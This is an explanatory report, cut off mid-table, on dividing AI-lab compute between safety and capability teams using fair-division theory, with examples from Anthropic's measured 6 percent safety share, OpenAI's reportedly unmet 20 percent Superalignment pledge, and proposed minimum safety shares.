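# Dividing a fixed compute budget between AI safety and capability teams: which guarantees of fair division hold

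## The compute pool, the teams and the terms of fair division

Fair division, a field shared between mathematics and economics, studies how to split a resource among parties who may value its parts differently. Its results are guarantees, such as proportionality and envy-freeness. A division is proportional if each of *n* parties receives at least one *n*-th of the whole by its own estimate, and envy-free if no party would rather have another's share. The usual textbook example is dividing a cake, but in an AI lab the scarce resource is chip time. Capability teams, which work to make models stronger, and safety teams, which work to make them less likely to cause harm, both want more of it. The same chips also have to serve the lab's customers.

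### What the pool contains

The pool is the compute available for division in one budget period. Its natural unit is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains and runs many AI models, working for one hour. Labs use many kinds of chips, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them all into equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's H100. Its median estimate for Anthropic in December 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 842,000 to about 1.7 million. For OpenAI the median is 1.74 million. A fleet of Anthropic's estimated size, running continuously for thirty days, supplies about 857 million H100-hours.

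Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models three uses that compete for these hours:

$$x + s + i = 1,$$

where *x* is the fraction that goes to capability research, *s* the fraction for safety research and *i* the fraction for inference, that is, running finished models for customers. Every unit has exactly one use, so a larger *s* has to come out of *x* or *i*.

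Most research compute seems to go to many separate pieces of work rather than one enormous training run, and a lab can give more or less to each. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced released models. Those runs took 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of money, and the shares of computation may differ because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

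The split of compute between research and serving customers differs between labs and changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was roughly half R&D and half inference, with a higher R&D share the year before. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill was 8.9 billion dollars for the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it for serving customers. Using Anthropic's accounts, Gan estimates that paying customers accounted for no more than 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Gan notes that the remainder overstates what research teams have to share, because it also covers free users and the company's internal use.

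### In what sense the pool is fixed

Anthropic's registration statement for its share offering, as quoted by Gan, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Fungible means that one unit can replace another. This seems to be a problem for any theory that assumes a fixed quantity, because executives can enlarge the researchers' pool whenever they like by moving chips from customers to researchers.

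The total is much harder to change. According to the same statement, again through Gan, Anthropic procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments well before it uses the machines, and demand has historically exceeded capacity. Within a month or a quarter, then, the lab has roughly the hours it contracted for, however it divides them. The mathematics requires the total to be "fixed" only in the sense that it doesn't depend on the division. The total can still grow from one period to the next. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 1.39 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2025 to 5.56 billion a year later, doubling about every six months.

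A lab can treat customers as a third party with a share of all its compute, or its executives can set the customers' allotment first and leave the rest to the teams. Gan's reference allocation gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. An equal share is 33.3 percent of all compute if customers count as a third party, and 27.5 percent if the two teams split only the research portion. The second arrangement fits a dispute between teams better, so this report uses "the pool" to mean the compute left for research after executives set the customers' allotment. Proportionality and envy-freeness then apply only to how the pool is divided, not to its size. If executives move a tenth of the pool to customers halfway through a quarter, every team can lose a tenth of its remaining hours without a breach of either guarantee.

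Compute is also not fully fungible. The registration statement warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, describes chips from three suppliers (Google, Amazon and Nvidia) and custom software, which took years to build, that lets work move among them.

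### Who decides

Rao's interview is one of the few public sources on how a lab budgets compute. According to the summary, Rao spends 30 to 40 percent of working time on compute, budgets it with a framework called the "cone of uncertainty", and can shift it between model development, internal use and customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

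Much less is public about how companies divide research compute among individual teams. Denain and Wu remark that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. The process plausibly has three stages, though this is only a sketch: executives set a budget for the period, teams submit requests, and executives settle the shares. Meeting requests that arrive between rounds takes either a reserve, which shrinks the pool for the main round, or a transfer from a team that already has its hours. A transfer can undo a guarantee that held under the original division.

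Executives have outside duties. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. But this duty doesn't specify a fraction, so a safety team could not use it to calculate the share of compute it is owed.

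### The measured share

In September 2026 Anthropic released a figure for safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their agents' actions, and where their compute goes. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

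Based on its usage from 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute went to safety work and about 12 percent to research and development that AI systems drive, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories may overlap, because the first is defined by what the work is for and the second by who leads it.

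The six percent is a share of R&D compute, not of all the compute the lab uses. If R&D took 70 percent of the total, safety would have about 4 percent of the total. In the fleet that Epoch AI estimates for December 2025, that would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. This figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines data from different dates and assumes the 70 percent share.

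One week is also a short sample. Suppose safety work uses a steady 6 units out of 100, and a capability run using 40 units ends. Until other work takes up those chips, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though safety work uses no more compute than before. The share also depends on which work Anthropic counts as safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports a further caution from the company that safety research usually uses less compute than frontier training, so the share does not directly measure the whole effort. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the safety teams could have used more compute.

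Comparisons with other labs are hard. Epoch AI has estimated total compute for five developers and, for OpenAI, the balance between R&D and inference, but these estimates don't show how much compute goes to safety. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety work, but that pledge doesn't measure how much it later used.

### Cut-and-choose

Suppose a safety team and a capability team must divide a pool of 100 GPU-hours, 50 on new chips and 50 on old ones. The safety team runs small experiments that work equally well on both, so it values every hour at 1 point. The capability team values an hour on a new chip at 1.6 points and an hour on an old chip at 0.4. Each team therefore values the whole pool at 100 points.

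The oldest procedure for two parties is cut-and-choose. One team cuts the pool into two pieces that it values equally, and the other takes the piece it prefers. If the safety team cuts, it can put the new chips in one piece and the old chips in the other, since it values each at 50 points. The capability team then takes the new chips, which it values at 80 points, and the safety team keeps the old ones.

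The chooser cannot envy the cutter, because it took the piece it preferred. The cutter does not envy the chooser either, because it made two pieces that it values equally. It is therefore sure of half the value, by its own estimate, whichever piece the chooser takes, and it does not need to know the other team's preferences or trust that team to choose sensibly. All this requires that the cutter can make two equal pieces, which is easy with hours but can be difficult with whole machines.

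Choosing is the better role. If the capability team cuts, one division it considers equal puts 31.25 hours of new chips, worth 50 points to it, on one side and everything else on the other. The safety team takes the second piece, which it values at 68.75 points, and leaves the capability team with 50. In both cases the cutter gets exactly its guarantee, and the chooser gets any surplus that comes from the teams' different preferences.

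The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus extended the question beyond two parties in *The Problem of Fair Division* (1948). It reports a procedure by Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster that guarantees proportionality, meaning that each of *n* parties gets a share it values at no less than 1/*n* of the whole. The economist Duncan Foley brought the other guarantee, envy-freeness, into economic theory in *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* (1967), which defines an allocation as equitable if nobody prefers another person's bundle.

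### The terms

$M$ is the pool, $A_i$ is the share of team $i$, and $n$ is the number of teams. The examples all use the same 100 hours, and S is the safety team and C is the capability team. C has the new chips and S has the old ones unless an example describes another division.

| Term | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation: what each possible share is worth to a team | $v_i(A)\ge 0$ for every part $A$ of $M$ | The new chips are worth 80 to C |
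| Additive valuation: a bundle is worth the sum of its parts | $v_i(A\cup B)=v_i(A)+v_i(B)$ if $A$ and $B$ do not overlap | New chips 80, old chips 20, both together 100 |
| Claim: the amount a team asks for | $c_i$ | S asks for 40 hours, so $c_S=40$ |
| Need: the amount beyond which more is of no use | $d_i$ = the least $x$ with $v_i(y)=v_i(x)$ for all $y\ge x$ | If S has experiments for only 30 hours, $d_S=30$, whatever it claims |
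| Entitlement (weight): the fraction due by a prior rule or promise | $w_i\ge 0$, with $\sum_i w_i=1$ | A charter promises S a fifth: $w_S=0.2$, $w_C=0.8$ |
| Proportionality | $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(M)/n$; weighted, $v_i(A_i)\ge w_i\,v_i(M)$ | S has 50 of 100 points and C has 80 of 100 |
| Envy-freeness | $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j)$ for all $j$; weighted, $v_i(A_i)/w_i\ge v_i(A_j)/w_j$ | S values both shares at 50; C values its own at 80 and the other at 20 |
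| Pareto efficiency | No division $B$ has $v_i(B_i)\ge v_i(A_i)$ for all $i$ and $>$ for some $i$ | Giving each team 25 hours of each chip fails: S can swap 10 new for 15 old, and both gain |
| Truthful rule: no team gains by misreporting | $v_i(f_i(v_i,r_{-i}))\ge v_i(f_i(r_i,r_{-i}))$ for every false report $r_i$ and all reports $r_{-i}$ by others, where $f_i$ is the share the rule gives team $i$ | A rule that halves each chip type and ignores all reports |

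Halving each chip type is truthful, proportional and envy-free, but it leaves both teams worse off than they could be. It ignores the teams' reports, so it makes no use of the fact that only one of them cares about getting new chips. Cut-and-choose does use the teams' preferences, which also makes it open to manipulation. A safety team that knows the capability team's preferences can divide the pool into 32 hours of new chips and everything else. The capability team values those pieces at 51.2 and 48.8 points, so it takes the first and leaves the safety team with 68 points instead of 50. If the safety team guesses those preferences wrong, it may end up with 32.

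Both guarantees compare a team's value for its own share only with that same team's value for something else, so doubling all of a team's points doesn't change whether either guarantee holds. A lab can therefore check both without deciding how much a safer model is worth relative to a stronger one.

One could argue that a lab should look for such an exchange rate because its teams, unlike heirs dividing an estate, work for one employer, which should put compute where it does the most good. Gan's model takes this approach. In it, a regulator chooses the shares that minimise the risk of catastrophe, subject to limits on lost customer services and on delay. In the baseline, raising safety's share from 5 to about 14.8 percent of all compute, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. But those numbers follow from judgments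 about risk that Gan borrows from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. Fair division requires much less information but answers a narrower question. It can show that a team has received its due, but not that the lab has used its compute wisely.

### How the two guarantees are related

With additive valuations, an envy-free division of the whole pool is always proportional. If team $i$ envies nobody, then $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j)$ for every team $j$, itself included. Adding up these $n$ inequalities gives

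$$n\,v_i(A_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_i(A_j)\;=\;v_i(M),$$

and dividing by $n$ gives proportionality. The lab must hand out everything for this to work. If it gives every team nothing, nobody envies anybody and nobody has a fair share.

For two teams, the converse also holds. If $v_1(A_1)\ge v_1(M)/2$, then by additivity $v_1(A_2)\le v_1(M)/2\le v_1(A_1)$, so team 1 does not envy team 2. With three teams, the converse can fail. Suppose a safety team values its own share at 40 percent of the pool and the shares of two capability teams at 50 and 10 percent. The safety team has more than a third of the pool by its own valuation, but it still envies the first capability team.

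Additivity is a strong assumption, and a team with a limited need violates it. Suppose hours are interchangeable and a team values *x* of them at $\min(x,d)$, so hours beyond its need *d* add no value. Two bundles that each meet this need are worth no more together than either is alone. The first result still holds but the converse for two teams fails, because the proof of the first requires only that the values of the parts sum to at least the value of the whole.

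Anthropic's 6 percent illustrates the difference between proportionality and envy-freeness. This example treats all safety work as one team and all capability work as another, gives them equal entitlements (a contestable premise), and measures the safety team's need *d* as a percentage of the research pool. The safety team's 6 percent is proportional if it is worth at least half as much to the team as the whole pool, which is true when *d* is at most 12. The team is free of envy only when *d* is at most 6, since otherwise the capability team's 94 percent would be worth more to it. A safety team that could use 10 percent of the pool would therefore have its proportional share but still envy the capability team, while one that could use 20 percent would have neither guarantee. Anthropic's remark that safety research usually takes less compute than frontier training is relevant to *d* but does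 not determine its value.

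## Equal shares, unequal entitlements and what can justify them

Suppose that all hours in the pool are interchangeable and that every team always prefers more of them. Team $i$'s share is then the fraction $x_i$ of the pool it receives, and the only envy-free division gives every team an equal share.

If the safety team S does not envy the capability team C, then $v_S(x_S)\ge v_S(x_C)$, and since S always prefers more compute, $x_S\ge x_C$. By the same reasoning, if C does not envy S, then $x_C\ge x_S$. So if neither team envies the other, their shares are equal, and if *n* teams divide the whole pool without envy, each gets 1/*n*.

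The argument for equal shares does not depend on how much good the compute does. Each team still gets half, even if the safety team gains almost nothing from its last thousand hours and the capability team badly needs them. The only exception is a team that already has all the compute it needs, because it no longer wants more. The exact condition for team $i$ is $x_i\ge\min(d_i,x_j)$ for every other team $j$, where $x_i$ is team $i$'s share and $d_i$ is its need. Some of the rules for dividing a pool when teams claim more than it holds build on this condition.

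Proportionality is looser. If each of two teams values a share at the square root of its size, it needs $\sqrt{x}\ge 1/2$, or a quarter of the pool, so any split from 25–75 to 75–25 will do. If value is linear in compute, proportionality again requires exactly half each. (If value rises faster than compute, as it can when a training run has a minimum size, there may be no proportional division at all.)

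Anthropic's measured split of its research compute is 6 percent for safety work and 94 percent for everything else, far from half each. If both sides still want more, defending such a split as fair requires counting the parties differently or giving them unequal weights.

### Who counts as a party

In a lab with one safety team and nine capability teams, safety's equal share is 10 percent if each team is a party. That share rises to 25 percent if the lab reorganises the nine capability teams into three, or if the safety team splits into three, even though nobody's work changes in either case. If the two sides are the parties instead, safety gets 50 percent, each capability team gets about 5.6 percent, and all nine envy the safety team. Equal shares for sides and equal shares for teams give the same division only when both sides have the same number of teams.

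Segal-Halevi and Nitzan (2016), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting among Families*, model fair division between groups as dividing land among families whose members disagree about its value. Each family gets one piece, however many members it has. The paper proposes three tests of fairness. A division is unanimously envy-free if every member of every family values the family's piece at least as much as any other piece. It is democratically envy-free if at least half the members of each family do, and average-envy-free if each family's average valuation of its own piece is at least as high as its average valuation of any other.

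The tests can give different results. In one of their examples, a family of three receives one district out of four. Two members value that district at 6 and 5 and the other three districts together at 3 and 4, so they are content. The third member values it at 1 and the rest at 8. For this family, the division passes the democratic test but fails the unanimous test. It also fails the average test, because the family's average value is 4 for its own district and 5 for the other three together.

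When all the compute is identical, every member who wants more for their side prefers the larger share, so all three tests require equal shares. The tests differ again when the pool contains unlike things, such as a calendar of machine time on which some groups want early dates and others late ones. Suppose two sides contain ten groups in all. The results of Segal-Halevi and Nitzan imply that satisfying every group can require cutting the calendar into ten blocks, and that no finite procedure is sure to find the cuts. But two blocks are always enough to satisfy at least half the groups on each side, and a procedure can find them by asking at most ten questions.

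The model fits land better than chips, though. All the members of a family can use their land at once, but only one safety group can use a given hour of chip time. A lab that divides compute between two sides therefore has to divide it again within each side, and must decide again who counts as a party.

### What the weights do

Now give each team an entitlement $w_i$, and let value be linear in compute, so that $v_i(x)=a_i x$. The number $a_i$ measures how valuable compute is to team $i$. Weighted proportionality requires

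$$a_i x_i\ge w_i a_i,\quad\text{so}\quad x_i\ge w_i .$$

The entitlements add up to 1 and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, so every inequality $x_i\ge w_i$ must be an equality. Weighted envy-freeness also gives $x_i=w_i$ if the lab hands out the whole pool. It requires $x_i/w_i\ge x_j/w_j$ for every pair of teams, in both directions, so the ratio is the same for all teams, and it equals 1 when the shares add up to 1.

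The $a_i$ cancel, so each team's fair share equals its weight, and a team that gets ten times as much value from each hour is not entitled to a larger share. This is useful for checking a lab that has announced its weights, but it doesn't help in choosing them. Every division of the pool is fair for some set of weights. Anthropic's 6 percent, for example, is exactly fair if safety's entitlement is 6 percent. An executive who can pick the weights after seeing the division can always pass the test, so the guarantee constrains the division only if somebody fixed the weights beforehand.

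Even weights fixed beforehand can leave the outcome open. Let the entitlements be 20 percent for safety and 80 percent for capability, and let both teams value a share at its square root. Weighted envy-freeness now requires

$$\frac{\sqrt{x_S}}{0.2}=\frac{\sqrt{x_C}}{0.8},\quad\text{so}\quad \frac{x_S}{x_C}=\frac{1}{16}\quad\text{and}\quad x_S=\frac{1}{17}\approx 5.9\%.$$

The capability team is due four times as much value, and with a square root it takes sixteen times as much compute to produce four times the value. Weighted proportionality, meanwhile, requires $\sqrt{x_S}\ge 0.2$ and $\sqrt{x_C}\ge 0.8$. Safety must have at least 4 percent and capability at least 64, so safety's share can be anything from 4 to 36 percent. Other curves give other answers for the same two entitlements:

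| Value of a share $x$ | Safety's share under weighted envy-freeness | Safety's share under weighted proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 20% | exactly 20% |
| $x^{3/4}$ | 13.6% | 11.7% to 25.7% |
| $x^{1/2}$ | 5.9% | 4% to 36% |
| $x^{1/4}$ | 0.4% | 0.2% to 59% |

All four curves describe a team that prefers more compute to less, so they rank every possible share in the same order and differ only in the value they assign to each. Unweighted envy-freeness depends only on that order, so it led to equal shares for every curve. Weighted envy-freeness also depends on the values themselves, because it divides each one by a weight.

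The square root is a plausible choice. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving the compute leaves about 71 percent of the pace. A lab that measured value by research pace could promise its safety team a fifth of the pool, give it 5.9 percent, and truthfully report that neither team has weighted envy.

The remedy is to state the entitlement in compute, so that safety gets 20 percent of the hours. Dividing the pool into five equal lots and giving one to safety and four to capability produces the same figure within fair division theory. Each lot then counts as one equal party, so the result again doesn't depend on the scale of value.

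### Moral claims and their strength

So the argument has to be about the weights. In philosophy, much of it goes back to John Broome's *Fairness* (1990). Broome separates two kinds of reason for giving somebody a good. Some concern the benefit that would result, and others are duties owed to the person, which Broome calls claims. "Moral claims" is a safer name here, because "claims" could be confused with the hours a team asks for. In Broome's account, fairness requires satisfying moral claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims get equal satisfaction, and a weaker claim gets less than a stronger one but still gets something.

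Broome illustrates the difference with a mission that will probably kill whoever goes on it. One candidate has talents that make success more likely, which is a good reason to send them. But their claim to be spared is as strong as anyone else's, so sending them for their talents is unfair, even if other considerations outweigh the unfairness.

The usual case for giving safety teams compute is that their work protects the public. That is a reason about benefits, and it does not give the team a moral claim of its own. One might reply that members of the public have the claim and the team holds compute on their behalf, somewhat as a trustee does. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the size of the share depend on what the public needs protecting from, which is a question about risk and not about how the lab treats its teams.

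Later writers have found gaps in Broome's account. Patrick Tomlin's *On Fairness and Claims* (2012) objects that if fairness consists in satisfying claims proportionally, it cannot determine how to distribute the claims themselves. The same problem arises with the weights. Conrad Heilmann and Stefan Wintein, in *How to Be Fairer* (2017), argue that fairness as respect for claims does not imply proportional division, because economists have studied other rules that also respect claims. They also find Broome's notion of a claim too narrow, and turn to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can obtain together as well as what each member can obtain alone. A lab can create a group claim by promising a fifth of its compute to "safety" when it has four safety teams. It then owes the teams something jointly, but the promise does not determine how much it owes each one.

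### Contribution

Capability teams could say they deserve more compute because their models earn the revenue that buys the chips. Rewarding contribution in compute creates a difficulty. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Fairness* (Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, 1974) shows that an economy where people differ in productivity and care about both goods and leisure may have no division that is both Pareto efficient and envy-free.

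To see why in the case of a lab, suppose the pool holds 100 units of compute and each team has one free week. A team can spend the week on its own research or on speeding up the lab's software, which leaves more compute for everybody. A week of software work by the capability team would save 10 units, and a week by the safety team would save 1. Keeping the week for its own research is worth 6 units of compute to the capability team and 3 to the safety team.

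The capability team's software work would add 10 units of compute, and its free week is worth 6 units to it. The safety team's work would add only 1 unit, and its free week is worth 3. With one exception, efficiency therefore requires the capability team to do the software work and the safety team to keep its week, which makes the pool 110 units. The capability team then avoids envy only if it gets at least 6 units more than the safety team, and the safety team avoids envy only if the capability team gets at most 3 units more, so no division of the pool satisfies both. In the exception, the safety team does software work and gets no compute, which leaves it envious.

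Pazner and Schmeidler later proposed a weaker standard in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (1978), under which everyone should be as well off as if all had received the same bundle. If that bundle is 52 units and a free week, the capability team gets 58 units and the safety team gets 52, and the safety team envies the capability team. If the bundle is 56.5 units and no free week, the capability team gets 56.5 and the safety team gets 53.5, and the capability team envies the safety team. As with the weights, someone has to choose the bundle.

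A lab can avoid the problem by paying for work in salaries and ignoring that work when dividing compute. But then a team's contribution can't justify giving it a larger share of compute.

### Need and risk

Need looks like a more promising ground for unequal entitlements, and Anthropic appeals to it when it remarks that safety research usually takes less compute than frontier training. But need depends partly on past budgets. A team that expects little compute hires and plans for small experiments, so a survey will then find that its needs are small. Capability teams can nearly always plan a larger training run, so entitlements based on need would give more weight to the side that wants more compute.

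A weight based on risk would depend on how much danger safety work can remove, so it has little reason to stay constant. In Gan's model of an 18-month period of rapid progress, safety compute taken from customers' allotment does the most good early, because knowledge gained early lowers the hazard in every remaining month. With this front-loading, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 25 percent.

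A fixed entitlement gives up this freedom, but Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be loses little in the cases the model covers, except when safety work also advances capability. I take this as modest support for simple fixed shares, but it doesn't determine which share to fix. That depends on the assumed hazard, so two executives who disagree about the hazard will disagree about the share.

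### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

A promise avoids that disagreement because it gives the team a moral claim, in Broome's sense, whatever the true level of risk. The best-known promise of compute for safety is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). It announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

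The promise appears again later in the announcement, with two changes. The compute is now to be used "over the next four years", and its purpose is "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expects "many teams to contribute".

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promise did not grow with the company. The yearly rate is unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said the company never explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

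If OpenAI had 100 machines in July 2023, the first reading would give the safety team 20 machines for four years, or 80 machine-years. The second would give it 5 machines for four years, or 20 machine-years. The third could give it the same total as the second, but with 2 machines for three years and 14 in the last. If the company's fleet doubled every year, it would have 800 machines by the start of the fourth year, and the 20 machines from the first reading, the most generous, would be only 2.5 percent of the fleet.

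Kahn's May 2024 report relies on about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team. They agreed that the team never had close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. It got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers could request extra capacity, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. According to the sources, the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

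Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. On the first account, the team suffered because it had lost Sutskever as its advocate, whereas on the second, OpenAI had not organised its budget around the promise even while he was advocating for the team.

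By the time Kahn's report appeared, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, which had about 25 members left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That September, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

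In a letter posted on Senator Schatz's website, senators had already asked OpenAI that summer what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. According to NDTV, the company answered that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", and added that it had said so the previous July.

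OpenAI's 2023 commitment was narrower than Altman's wording. The 2023 text does support OpenAI on one point, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute and did not reserve the whole amount for one of them. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. Altman's wording would let that existing work count towards the 20 percent. It also left out "secured to date", so a reader could easily think the promise covered 20 percent of all of OpenAI's compute.

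In a 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, excerpted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team say it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher on the team adds that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the reporters that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

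If the fleet of 100 machines had grown to 200 by then, 1 to 2 percent would be 2 to 4 machines. That is less than the 5 machines of the middle reading, but it fits the reading that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year. Taken literally, then, the promise cannot be shown to have been broken until July 2027, more than three years after OpenAI closed the team. I doubt that the researchers who joined in 2023 understood it that way, and Murati's reported answer suggests that the executives were not planning a large final year either. To serve as an entitlement, a promise has to fix the base, the amount due in each budget period, the kind of chip and who can demand it, and OpenAI's promise fixed only the base.

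In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, unrelated to the pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring models for misbehaviour uses compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI did not say how much it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of all its compute, the monitoring would use 2 percent of the total.

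### The case for leaving it to management

The same history can also be used to argue against entitlements. Kahn reports that after Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones. If they were right, an enforceable entitlement would have tied a large amount of compute, for four years, to a research programme the company no longer thought was the best one. Executives can compare projects across the whole lab and move compute when one project fails or another suddenly needs more. Teams also don't own the company's chips. On this view, executives who give a safety team less compute than it wants are setting priorities and do not wrong the team.

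I think this is a good argument for letting executives choose among safety projects, but a much weaker one for letting them choose how much compute safety gets in total. Saunders told the senators that companies across the industry have incentives to prioritize rapid development, and an executive under that pressure will find the case for one more capability run persuasive every quarter. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. An entitlement is supposed to replace a share that depends on one person's standing. A lab could fix a minimum for safety work as a whole and let its managers decide everything else, including the division among safety teams.

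### Proposed minimum shares

Several people have proposed such minimums, though the percentages refer to different things. Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues (2024) want at least a third of AI R&D money spent on safety and ethical use. Budgets cover staff as well as chips, so a company could meet this target by funding many researchers and little compute.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's example of a legal minimum. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. At most 5 percent remains for anything else. Safety research would therefore get at least 83 percent of the research pool, the compute that does not serve customers, although 25 percent sounds lower than a third. The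 main purpose is to slow capability research, and the safety minimum is partly a means to that. A later plan from the same group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), caps capability research directly.

A third proposal, ptd's *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), would have companies commit now to giving safety at least 25 percent of their compute once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and higher percentages after that. ptd bases the 25 percent on nuclear plants, putting the lower end of safety's share of their capital costs at 20 to 30 percent.

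ptd also bases the trigger on a comparison of disasters. ptd considers the 2026 theft of about $3 to $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, but calls this heavily simplified. On that assumption, the 36 points from 169 to 205 would multiply the danger by about 147 and raise the loss to roughly $440 to $880 billion, a range that includes Chernobyl's cost of about $700 billion.

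Both halves of this arithmetic are weakly supported. The cost of a reactor's safety equipment is weak evidence of how much compute alignment research can use, and one theft is too little to base a scale of danger on. ptd acknowledges that the demand is not enough, since one forecast puts AI that outperforms top experts at 210 points, only 5 above the trigger. The argument for the demand is that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent for stronger commitments.

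| Share for safety | Share of what | As a share of the research pool |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for July 2026: about 6% | R&D compute | 6% |
| Gan's reference allocation: 5% | All compute | 9% |
| ptd's minimum at 205 points: 25% | Compute | 25%, or about 36% if it means all compute and research uses 70% of that |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum: a third | R&D budgets | 33%, if compute follows money |
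| Lifland and colleagues' minimum: 25% | All compute, with at least 70% for customers | At least 83% |

Even the lowest of the three proposals would require Anthropic to raise safety's share of research compute about fourfold. According to EconoTimes, the company's September analysis included reserving resources for safety work as one example of what tracking compute might allow.

A minimum gives safety teams weighted proportionality, measured in compute, and guarantees capability teams nothing. It can also exceed what safety teams are able to use. If Lifland and colleagues' rule took effect while safety researchers had work for only 10 percent of a company's compute, the other 15 percent would sit idle or go to work done only to satisfy the rule. Idle chips would still serve that proposal's purpose, which is to slow capability research, but they would be wasted if the minimum were meant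 to give safety research its due share.

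## Rules for when teams ask for more compute than there is

Even after a lab decides how much compute safety work should get, individual teams can request more in total than is available. Economists call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, because the standard example is a failed company that owes its creditors more than it has left. Barry O'Neill formalized it in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1982). Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) surveys much of the large literature that followed.

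Suppose the pool holds $E$ hours of identical compute and team $i$ claims $c_i$ of them. The claims add up to $C$, which is at least $E$. A rule then chooses awards $x_i$ that satisfy

$$0\le x_i\le c_i\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i x_i=E.$$

Most of this literature assumes that the claims are known. A court can check the debts that creditors claim, but a lab team's claim is only a request, so the assumption fits labs less well. The rules are easiest to compare if we first assume that each team claims exactly what it needs, and then drop that assumption.

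### Four rules and five teams

Thomson describes many rules, and *Historical claims problems* (2025) treats four as the most prominent:

| Rule | Award to team $i$ | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|
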